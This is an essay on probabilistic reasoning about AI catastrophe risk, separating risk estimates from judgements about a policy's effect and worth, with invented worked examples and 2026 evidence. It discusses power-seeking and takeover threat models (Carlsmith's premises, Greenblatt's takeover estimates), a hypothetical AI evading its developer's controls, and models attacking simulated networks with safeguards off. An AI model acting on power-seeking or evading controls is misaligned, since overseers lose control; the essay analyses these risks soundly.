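# Revising beliefs about AI risk separately from judgements about AI policy

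## Judging the risk, the effect of a policy and its worth

Researchers, forecasters and politicians disagree about how likely advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause a catastrophe and about what governments should do about it. New evidence can bear on one of these questions without bearing on the other, but the two are easy to confuse. A person who comes to think AI is more dangerous may at once become more supportive of regulation, and a person who thinks a proposed regulation is foolish may start to doubt the danger. Working out which question the evidence bears on requires a few distinctions and some probability theory.

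The United States has no law requiring a company to get a government licence before it trains or sells a very capable AI model, though some members of Congress want one. *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, September 2026) reported on a bill that would ban AI that far surpasses people and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill would also require companies to get government authorization to develop or distribute advanced models, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide). It remains in committee, and *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (The Standard) noted that the Trump administration's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release. The example used here is the licensing requirement alone, without the ban.

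Ruth and Daniel both think there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century if no licensing law passes, but Ruth supports the law and Daniel opposes it. Helen thinks the chance is 1%, Owen thinks it is 20%, and both support the law. All four people are invented, and so are the numbers below, which show one way they could have reached these positions without a mistake in reasoning. The policy effect is the risk without the policy minus the risk with it, in percentage points.

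| Person | Risk without the law | Risk with the law | Policy effect | View of the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 10% | 6% | 4 points | Supports |
| Daniel | 10% | 9.5% | 0.5 points | Opposes |
| Helen | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 points | Supports |
| Owen | 20% | 17% | 3 points | Supports |

Ruth and Daniel agree about the danger but disagree about what licensing would do. She expects inspectors to catch dangerous models before release, while he expects them to lag years behind the companies. Daniel and Helen agree exactly about what the law would achieve, but she supports it and he opposes it, because she thinks cutting the risk of catastrophe by half a point is worth some years of slower medical research and he does not. Owen thinks AI is twice as dangerous as Ruth does, yet he expects the law to achieve less than she does.

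The three judgements are how likely the harm is under a stated course of action, how much a policy would change that likelihood, and whether the change is worth the policy's drawbacks.

An estimate of AI risk means little until it specifies an outcome and a date. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and other forecasters estimated the chance of various disasters. Its research director, Ezra Karger, discussed the results with Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The organisers spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to extinction. The AI experts gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 12% chance that it would kill more than a tenth of humanity by then.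 Two people who put AI risk at 3% and 12% may therefore agree, because they may be estimating different outcomes.

The second judgement is about cause and effect, and is as factual as the first, though people often treat it as political opinion because it concerns a policy. It depends on whether a licensing office could recognise a dangerous model, whether developers could reach the same capabilities using less training compute than the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and whether some of them would move to countries with laxer rules. Values can't settle these questions. Someone who cares only about human survival can still be wrong about whether licences help, and might even back a law that raises the risk, in which case the policy effect is negative.

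It is also easy to overlook the question of how much a policy would reduce the risk. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, starts from a remark by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance that "things go really, really badly" at 25%. It ends by demanding that Congress enact licensing, independent safety evaluation, liability and financial backstops before Anthropic sells shares to the public. It argues that only regulation in advance can work, because no one can pay compensation for an existential catastrophe. That is a good reason to doubt that liability alone would be enough, but it doesn't show that licensing would be. The 25% estimate is compatible with a risk of 24% under a licensing law, or of 5%, and a reader alarmed by the estimate still has to judge which is closer to the truth.

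Only the third judgement rests on values. It has facts in it too, such as how many months a licence application would take, or whether the critics whom The Standard mentions are right that slower development would weaken American competitiveness. But Daniel and Helen could agree on every such figure and still differ over how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth. (How cleanly facts and values come apart is itself in dispute.)

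Some people would discard the first judgement, the estimate of the risk. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues for this in the case of human extinction from AI. Even if it is right, and no one can say whether 1% or 20% is the better number, we can still judge a policy's effect and its worth. A law that removes a tenth of the risk lowers it by 0.1 percentage points if the risk is 1%, and by 2 points if it is 20%. The choice between the two numbers affects the decision only if the law is worth having at one of them and not at the other. The number also limits how much good a policy can do, so Helen, who puts the risk at 1%, cannot credit any policy with reducing it by more than one point.

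### Conditional and overall estimates

Each figure in the table is a conditional estimate, which gives the probability of the catastrophe assuming either that the law passes or that it does not. Most numbers that people quote in public are overall estimates, which average over the policies that governments and companies might adopt.

An overall probability is a weighted average of conditional ones. *Bayes' Theorem* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) gives an example. About 2.4 million of the 275 million Americans alive on 1 January 2000 died that year, so one picked at random had a 0.87% chance of dying. Among the 16.6 million aged 75 or over, 1.36 million died, or 8.2%. For everyone younger, the rate works out at 0.4%. The overall rate is the average of these two rates weighted by group size, with 6% of the population at 8.2% and 94% at 0.4%. In a country with a larger share of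 old people, the overall rate would be higher even if the death rate within each group were the same.

Now write C for the catastrophe and L for the passing of the law, and read the vertical line as "given":

P(C) = P(L) × P(C | L) + P(not L) × P(C | not L)

If Ruth thinks the law has a 25% chance of passing, her overall estimate is a quarter of 6% plus three quarters of 10%, or 9%. If an election raises that chance to 75%, her overall estimate drops to 7%, even though she has learned nothing new about AI.

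Some published risk estimates already include the expected effect of efforts to reduce the risk. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century, meaning extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's potential, at one in six from all sources together. He explained in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) that this figure allows for a serious effort to reduce the risks. If humanity carried on mostly ignoring them, his estimate would be about one in three. His one in six is therefore not directly comparable with another writer's estimate for a world that does nothing.

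Even the pair of figures is consistent with very different views of what policy can do. You get one in six if a response is certain and halves the risk, but also if there is an even chance of a response and it would remove the risk completely.

Lower estimates of AI risk also include forecasts of policy. Superforecasters are generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts in tournaments. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues identified those in the 2022 tournament from their earlier answers to short-run questions. As a group, they gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with the AI experts' 3%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the less worried participants were more confident that regulation or some other limit would slow AI down, and that people would decline to use dangerous systems. He cautioned that this summary depends on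 how his research staff interpreted an enormous volume of written argument. Still, the 0.38% is awkward to cite against regulation, because some of the forecasters may have assumed there would be regulation when they made their estimates.

An overall estimate of risk cannot be completely separated from policy. Averaging over the policies that governments might adopt requires some view of which ones they will adopt, and a forecaster who gives the matter no thought has usually just assumed that things will go on as they are. A conditional estimate avoids this because the forecaster stipulates the policy instead of predicting it, so Ruth's 10% stays the same however Congress votes.

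The stipulation has to be clear, which is harder than it looks. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he made the overall figure his main one partly because "business as usual" is so difficult to define. It could mean that spending on safety stays flat or that it keeps growing at its present rate. He conceded that overall estimates are difficult too, because the forecaster has to guess whether people will take the forecaster's advice. A narrow condition such as "Congress passes no licensing law before 2040" is less ambiguous than business as usual, but the forecaster still has to guess what other governments and the companies will do.

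An overall estimate of risk can fall because people have reduced the risk or because they have learned that it was always smaller than they feared. Ord's *The Precipice Revisited* gives an example of each from climate change. Efforts to limit emissions have put the world on a lower emissions path than it would otherwise have taken. Climate scientists have also narrowed the likely range for how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually produce, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. This made extreme warming less probable, but policy didn't cause the change. An estimate conditional on no climate action would fall only in response to the scientific finding.

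Subtracting one conditional estimate from another can give the wrong answer about a policy's effect. Ord expects near misses to frighten governments into acting, and if he is right, laws will tend to pass when AI has turned out to be dangerous. Suppose AI is equally likely to prove hard or easy to control. If it is hard, the risk of catastrophe is 30% without a licensing law and 20% with one; if it is easy, the risk is 2% without the law and 1% with it. The law lowers the risk either way, by 5.5 percentage points on average. But suppose also that Congress has an 80% chance of passing it if AI is hard to control and a 10% chance if AI is easy to control. The chance of catastrophe is then about 18% given that the law has passed and about 7% given that it has not. Subtracting one from the other would wrongly suggest that licensing adds 11 points of risk. The second judgement, about the policy's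 effect, compares the same world with and without the law, and the figures in the table of Ruth, Daniel, Helen and Owen should be read that way.

### Changing an estimate when evidence arrives

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a probability, and it is simplest to apply using odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true as it is if the claim is false. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

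Arbital's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* works through an example in which 20% of a group of students have an invented disease. A test comes up positive for 90% of the sick students and 30% of the healthy ones, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 3. This raises the odds that a student is sick from 1 to 4 to 3 to 4, a probability of 3 in 7, or about 43%. Counting students gives the same answer, since in a group of 100, 18 would be sick and test positive and 24 would be healthy and test positive, so 18 of the 42 students with positive results would be sick. A positive result from a test that caught 60% of the sick and wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy would be exactly as informative, because the strength of the evidence depends only on the likelihood ratio, which is again 3.

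The rule also applies to a conditional estimate, provided the assumption stays fixed. Say that Helen and Owen each estimate the chance of a catastrophe without a licensing law, Helen at 1% and Owen at 20%. They then read about an AI system that evaded its developer's controls, and on that same assumption both judge the report three times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Owen's estimate rises to 43%. Helen's odds go from 1:99 to 3:99, which puts her estimate at a little under 3%. His estimate rose 23 points and hers rose two because they started from different estimates. They gave the evidence the same weight, so the smaller change doesn't show that Helen is stubborn.

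In the disease example, the 90% and the 30% come from counting patients. No one has a set of past AI catastrophes to count, so the likelihood ratio for a report like this one is a judgement, which motivated reasoning can distort. Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence partly by whether its conclusion is welcome. Suppose two readers start at 20% and would both settle on a ratio of 3 if they read the report fairly. One dislikes licensing, finds reasons to think the report overblown, halves the ratio to 1.5, and ends at 27%. The other has wanted a licensing law for years, doubles the ratio to 6, and ends at 60%. Each reader's final odds are off by a factor of two. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the report is if a catastrophe is coming with how probable it is if none is, and the merits of a licensing law don't affect either probability.

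## Splitting a risk estimate into parts and stating its policy assumptions

A forecaster has to specify the outcome, the date and the policy assumption before splitting an estimate into parts. Published surveys and forecasts differ on all three.

### How the wording changes the question

A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience of a lecture at Harvard almost the same question, but told them to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Before the lecture, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% band.

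The researchers answering the 2023 question had to give an overall estimate, while the Harvard respondents had to give a conditional one, so only the researchers had reason to give a lower number if they expected strict regulation.

We can't tell from these surveys how much of the gap comes from the extra clause. Kestin and Soares think it may have pushed answers up. But their respondents had also chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, picked from seven bands instead of writing in a number, and answered more than two years after the researchers did. To isolate the effect of the clause, a survey would have to show it to a random half of its respondents.

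Neither question includes a date. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) covers the next few thousand years, so someone who expects AI research to stall for a century could reasonably give a high estimate for the paper's question and a very low one for the risk by 2100.

Risk estimates also differ in the outcome they cover. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), people who quote a "P(doom)", or probability of doom, may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, and there is no standard method for calculating it. Cappelen and colleagues include futures in which people can no longer make meaningful choices about their lives, but not futures in which AI systems hold political power and leave people considerable personal freedom. Some of the Harvard audience may well have counted futures of the second kind as severe disempowerment.

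One person's estimate can also vary widely with the policy assumption. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated the risk of an AI takeover at different levels of political will. The estimate was 7% with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, and 75% with almost no dedicated effort. These scenarios differ in many ways, so the 68-point difference isn't the effect of any single law.

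### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to split an estimate of AI risk into parts is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (April 2021), which predates the release of ChatGPT. It considers one route to catastrophe, in which AI systems seek power over people in ways nobody intended. Carlsmith broke this route into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each one a probability conditional on all the earlier ones being true.

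| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that confer power, makes plans, and understands what gaining power would involve | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
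| Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. Treating the first premise as certain would raise the product only to about 8%, so greater confidence that the technology will arrive can't by itself explain the increase.

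Carlsmith didn't claim much precision. When he used low and high values for all six premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. The six numbers are more useful for locating a disagreement than for settling it. A reader who thinks the risk is 30% can use the table to find which premise they and Carlsmith disagree about.

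Expectations about policy affect at least three of the premises, though none of them mentions a law. On the third, Carlsmith thought that regulation and liability would make companies less willing to deploy systems they weren't sure of. He gave the fourth a 35% chance of being false, partly because he expected smaller accidents to come first and people to respond to them. On the fifth, he thought the world might still bring the problem under control after a trillion-dollar disaster, and elsewhere in the report he imagined recalls, new laws, international agreements and even large-scale bans.

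His 5% is therefore an overall estimate that includes forecasts of policy. Anyone who wanted his estimate for a world with no new regulation would have to ask him to re-estimate the third, fourth and fifth probabilities, because the table has no separate line for policy that they could delete.

### Giving policy a place of its own

Cappelen and colleagues start from the opposite end and ask how humanity might survive. They describe four ways:

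- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI arrives, but its goals keep it from destroying us.
- People reliably detect and disable any system that does have destructive goals.

Catastrophe requires all four to fail. They calculate its probability by multiplying the chance that the first fails by the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. They compare this to being stranded on an island to which two companies might send a boat. To estimate your chance of rescue, it is useful to ask whether the second company will send a boat even if the first does not.

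Because the ban is a separate item, a reader can remove it and multiply the other three failure probabilities to get the risk without a ban, as long as the estimates for the third and fourth items assume there is no ban. A reader can't do this with Carlsmith's premises. The risk without a ban still depends on other policies, since a law requiring companies to monitor their systems would affect the fourth item.

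The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog split his risk estimate into five stages in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a review of the book behind the Harvard lecture. He put the chance that no one ever builds superintelligent AI at 10%. If someone does, he gave a 70% chance that ordinary training makes it safe, and if that fails, a 70% chance that more sophisticated methods work. If those fail too, he gave a 60% chance that a near miss leads people to shut the dangerous systems down. If they don't, he gave a 20% chance that AI couldn't defeat humanity anyway. On these estimates, the chance that all five protections fail is 90% × 30% × 30% × 40% × 80%, or 2.6%.

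Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked the blogger what the stages meant. The 10% covered everything up to the very distant future and included the possibility of a global ban. The 60% also involved a worldwide ban, but one that came after AI systems had done something frightening. Harms objected to treating "we might stop" as a reason for a low estimate, because a single number then doesn't show how bad things would be if we didn't stop.

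The arithmetic supports him. Removing the shutdown and ban from the fourth stage raises the blogger's risk estimate to 6.5%, two and a half times the number he published. The first-stage ban can't be removed in the same way, because he gave a single combined figure for a ban and technical failure.

### When multiplication misleads

Nate Soares, who gave the Harvard lecture and co-wrote the survey, thinks Carlsmith's 5% is much too low and partly blames the method. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* he argued that people trying to look reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability near 50%. Multiplying *n* such probabilities gives about 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject, which is 12.5% for three steps and about 1.5% for six. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the book's other author, named this the multiple-stage fallacy.

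Soares got 77% from a three-premise version of Carlsmith's argument and 69% from the six-premise version, though both describe the same kind of catastrophe, and he thought both figures were too low. Carlsmith's own three-premise version comes to 65% × 35% × 20%, or about 5%, which matches his six-premise estimate. This match is a weak check because he deliberately kept his numbers consistent and admitted that he had grown used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

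The more serious mistake is to judge each step as if the earlier ones had not happened. Suppose AI is equally likely to prove hard or easy to control, and a catastrophe requires six steps. Each step has a 90% chance of happening if AI is hard to control and a 10% chance if it is easy. Taken alone, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying the six together gives 1.6%. The correct answer is about 27%, because all six steps happen 53% of the time in the half of cases where AI is hard to control, and almost never in the other half.

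Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer if each one assumes the earlier steps have happened. Once the first step has happened, AI is probably hard to control, so the chance of the second is 82%, and after that the chance of the third is 89%. A forecaster who knows the rule but only raises the later steps from 50% to 60% will still get an estimate that is far too low. Harms thinks Bentham's Bulldog made this mistake. Bentham's Bulldog said explicitly that he had conditioned each stage on the failure of the earlier ones, but Harms replied that he hadn't updated far enough.

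Carlsmith answered Soares that some claims do require many things to happen. Multiplying the probabilities is appropriate when, for example, someone predicts that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. He added that reducing an argument to one or two premises can hide how much it requires. Where a common cause links several steps, he would rather make that cause a separate premise. In the example above, that means first asking whether AI is hard to control, then estimating the six steps separately for each answer.

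The bias can also inflate the risk estimate. Harms imagines someone who says that to survive the next hundred years we must survive AI in 2026, then in 2027, and so on, and who gives us a 99% chance each year because that seems modest. This implies a 63% chance that AI kills everyone. A long chain makes the risk look small if every step must go wrong for catastrophe to happen, and large if every step must go right for us to survive. Carlsmith restated his argument in positive terms and got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe, but this doesn't independently support his 5% risk estimate because, as Soares pointed out, any one of six pieces of good news is enough to save us in that version. Soares wanted to test the estimate with a list of things that must *all* go right. His example had three items, at 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that humanity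 might survive without all three going right, so that list would exaggerate the danger.

### Other routes to the same outcome

A chain also leaves out other routes to catastrophe, so Carlsmith called his product a lower bound. For instance, someone might build a power-seeking system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, and he would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. He left out people deliberately using AI to do harm, which was outside his question.

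The omission matters more for Bentham's Bulldog, who thinks misuse is a bigger danger than misaligned AI. Harms reports that he puts the risk from misuse at 8%. If the two risks don't overlap, they total more than 10%, about four times the 2.6% from the five stages. Quoting the 2.6% as his estimate of AI risk in general would therefore be badly wrong.

The remedy is to add routes together as well as multiplying steps. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) does this with the formula

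p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives and p₂ the chance that it then takes over. The takeover is harmless only if the AI is well aligned with human interests and corrigible, meaning that people can still correct it. The first term covers failures of alignment, and the second covers AI that is aligned but not corrigible. If all four probabilities are 50%, the formula gives 19%, whereas multiplying the four together would give 6%. The formula has no term for policy, so a forecaster who expected strict laws would have to adjust the four probabilities to allow for them.

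The philosopher Leonard Dung proposes comparing two risk estimates that omit different things. The total risk from a list of routes to catastrophe is a lower bound because the list will probably miss some routes, while the risk calculated from a list of ways to survive is an upper bound because that list will probably miss some ways. He thinks Cappelen and colleagues, for example, pay too little attention to a future in which many powerful AI systems hold one another in check, even if few of them share human goals. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

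This works only if the probabilities on both lists are sound. A cautious forecaster might give each of the four ways of surviving in *AI Survival Stories* a 50% chance of failing, and arrive at a risk of 6%. If the four tend to fail together, the true risk could be far higher, so 6% is not an upper bound. Soares's objection is about the probabilities given to the listed scenarios, which Dung's test for missing scenarios does not check.

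A simpler check is to write down a direct estimate of the risk before multiplying. If the direct estimate is 20% and the product is 5%, the forecaster should look for a missing route to the catastrophe, or for a late step that should have been much more probable given the early ones. The size of the gap doesn't show which number is wrong, and sometimes the direct estimate has to change because the forecaster had not noticed how much must happen for the catastrophe to occur.

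### A baseline with invented numbers

The licensing law that Ruth, Daniel, Helen and Owen disagreed about would apply in one country. Miriam, who is also invented, is considering broader binding limits on AI development, called "the controls" here, which need both a law and coordination between developers or states. She is estimating the risk that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, by 2100. Her numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic simple and are not forecasts.

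| Part of the estimate | Miriam's invented figure |
|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capability arrives by 2100 | 60% |
| A law passes | 80% |
| Coordination holds, given that a law has passed | 50% |
| Catastrophe, given the capability and controls | 5% |
| Catastrophe, given the capability and no controls | 20% |
| Catastrophe without the capability | 0% |

The chance that controls are in force is 80% × 50%, or 40%. The 50% must be her estimate of the chance that coordination holds if the law passes, since the public alarm that gets a law passed might also help coordination to hold. If the law passes but coordination fails, she counts that as having no controls.

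Her two conditional estimates and her overall estimate are:

- Without controls: 60% × 20% = 12%
- With controls: 60% × 5% = 3%
- Overall: (40% × 3%) + (60% × 12%) = 1.2% + 7.2% = 8.4%

The policy effect is 12% minus 3%, or 9 percentage points. Subtracting 3% from the overall 8.4% would give only 5.4 points, because the 8.4% already includes a 40% chance of controls.

Miriam makes two simplifying assumptions that let her subtract one conditional estimate from the other. She assumes that controls are just as likely whether AI proves hard or easy to control, which avoids the problem of laws passing mainly in the more dangerous worlds. She also assumes that controls make dangerous AI safer without making it less likely to arrive. A successful ban on research would also lower the 60%, and its effect would be larger.

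Miriam should answer 8.4% to a survey that uses the 2023 researchers' question with the date 2100 added. She should answer 12% if the survey also includes the assumption that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded.

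## Which part of the estimate a piece of evidence should change

Miriam's overall estimate of 8.4% depends on five figures. She gives a 60% chance that AI with dangerous capability arrives by 2100, an 80% chance that a law passes, and a 50% chance that coordination then holds. Once the capability exists, she puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% with controls and 20% without them. When she reads news about AI, she should work out which of these figures it bears on, change that one, and recalculate. If she adjusts the 8.4% directly, she won't be able to tell afterwards whether she learned something about the technology or about politics.

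Most of the relevant news is about what AI can do, whether developers and states will coordinate, what regulation will achieve, or how well safety techniques work. Each revision below starts from Miriam's original figures, which are invented.

### What AI can do

Suppose Miriam sees a test result that she thinks is three times as likely if dangerous AI is coming by 2100 as if it isn't. Her 60% estimate, which is odds of 3 to 2, rises to odds of 9 to 2, or 82%. She has learned nothing about how likely controls are or how well they work, so she leaves the other four figures alone. Her risk without controls rises from 12% to 16.4%, her risk with controls from 3% to 4.1%, and her overall estimate from 8.4% to 11.5%. The policy effect also grows from 9 to 12.3 percentage points, because there is more danger for the controls to reduce.

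She would be wrong to apply the ratio of 3 to the 8.4% itself. That would give about 22%, but even certainty that the capability is coming could only raise her overall estimate to 14%. The capability also arrives in more than half of the futures without a catastrophe, so the test result is fairly probable in those futures too. On her figures, the result is only about 1.4 times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.

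The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) produced a result of this kind in 2026. AISI measures how well AI models can hack by having them attack simulated company networks called "cyber ranges". In April, its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step range that AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May.

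The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended network. AISI later built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that two OpenAI models had solved it. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

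AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A result that surprises experts isn't necessarily strong evidence. The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which here is how probable the result is if dangerous capability is coming, divided by how probable it is if it isn't. If Miriam had given the result a 3% chance in both cases, it would astonish her but give her no reason to change her estimate.

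She also has to allow for how AISI ran the test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) noted that the range had automated protection but no human defenders. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. A mistake like this makes the range easier to solve whether or not dangerous capability is coming, so it tends to push the likelihood ratio towards 1. Say Miriam thinks a correctly built range had a 45% chance of being solved in 2026 if the capability is coming and a 15% chance if it isn't. For the range with the faulty router, she might put these at 60% and 40%. The ratio is then 1.5 instead of 3, so the result raises her probability that the capability is coming from 60% to 69% and her overall estimate to 9.7%.

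That discount could be too large. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy, so the range was not easy for every model. AISI also thinks the Astra models can probably do more than it measured, according to Engadget.

AISI had switched off the safeguards that make the public versions of these models refuse to help with hacking, so the result is evidence about what the models can do, not about how well the safeguards work. It gives Miriam no reason to change her 5% or her 20%.

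The date in her question also affects how much Miriam should revise. According to its May post, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened this estimate to 4.7 months. Faster doubling is good evidence that dangerous AI, if it arrives at all, will arrive by 2030. It is much weaker evidence about whether dangerous AI will arrive by 2100, because a slower trend would also have had time to get there. A forecaster with a 2030 deadline should therefore revise more than Miriam does.

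Some arguments about a model's capability concern only how it compares with other models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reported that sceptics had accused Anthropic of exaggerating, with some pointing out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. That is a fair reason to doubt that Mythos was exceptional. But if two companies have models this good at hacking, Miriam has no less reason to think that dangerous capability is coming.

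### Whether coordination will hold

Now suppose Miriam becomes more confident that developers and states would keep to an agreement. If a law passes, she now puts the chance that coordination holds at 75% instead of 50%. This raises her estimate of the chance of controls from 40% to 60% and lowers her overall risk estimate from 8.4% to 6.6%. She still puts the risk at 3% with controls and 12% without them, because she has learned nothing new about AI itself.

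Anthropic's withdrawal of a safety pledge in February 2026 looks like direct evidence on coordination. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, set out the safety measures it would need at each level of AI capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate measures in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0 dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted one executive explaining that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

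The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now regard all such promises from AI companies as worthless. On that view, Miriam should lower her 50% estimate.

But her 50% is the chance that coordination holds *once a law has passed*. Anthropic said it dropped the pledge because it bound Anthropic and not its competitors, and a law that bound them all would remove much of that reason. Semafor added that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. If they meant it, companies might be fairly willing to comply with a common rule. But they might also have been looking for an excuse, and the withdrawal shows that a company under competitive pressure will abandon a promise that puts it at a disadvantage.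 A state under similar pressure might abandon a treaty. Since there is evidence for both raising and lowering the estimate, Miriam could reasonably leave it at 50%.

She should reconsider the 20%, her chance of catastrophe if the capability arrives without controls. If she had been counting on companies to stop voluntarily when their models became too dangerous, she should raise it, because they are now less likely to stop. Raising it to 22% takes her risk without controls to 13.2% and her overall estimate to 9.1%. If she never expected the companies to keep such promises, she has already allowed for this and needn't change anything.

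Evidence about coordination between states is harder to interpret. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up a regular dialogue on AI, which the US government calls "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Both governments said they would discuss AI's risks and benefits and open a channel for communicating about incidents, according to official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report from 聯合新聞網, gave 27 November as the date of the next round.

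Bessent then announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, he said American companies must keep their lead and restrictions on selling advanced chips to China would stay (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement after the talks included the military agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

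None of this limits how either country develops AI. Rivals usually talk whether or not they eventually agree to binding limits, so the likelihood ratio can't be far above 1. If Miriam puts it at about 1.2, her probability that coordination holds rises from 50% to 55% and her overall estimate falls from 8.4% to 8.0%. A treaty with inspections would justify a much larger change, because two governments that meant to cheat would be less likely to sign one.

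### Whether a law passes and whether it works

Two different pieces of bad news about regulation can have almost the same effect on an overall risk estimate. Suppose Miriam first gets news that lowers her estimate of a law's chance of passing from 80% to 40%. Controls are then 20% likely, and her overall risk estimate rises to 10.2%. Her estimates of the risk with and without controls stay the same, so the controls would still reduce the risk by 9 percentage points if governments adopted them.

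Starting again from the baseline, she might instead learn that controls work badly, perhaps because inspectors are poor at spotting dangerous models. She then raises the chance of catastrophe given both controls and the capability from 5% to 12%. Her estimate of the risk with controls rises from 3% to 7.2%, while her estimate without them stays at 12%, since poor inspectors make no difference where there are no inspections. Her overall estimate is 10.1%, nearly the same as in the previous example, but the policy effect has fallen from the baseline's 9 points to 4.8. Someone deciding whether to campaign for the law needs to know which of the two changes happened, and can't learn that from the overall estimate.

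Trump's speeches are evidence about whether a law will pass. VOA quoted him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. It also reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development. A president who opposes regulation makes an American law less likely while he is in office. But Trump's term ends in January 2029 and Miriam's 80% covers the period to 2100, so she should revise it by less than someone forecasting the next two years. She shouldn't also lower her 50% for coordination because of the speeches, since that figure already assumes a law has passed, which would mean that the opposition had lost or Trump had changed his mind.

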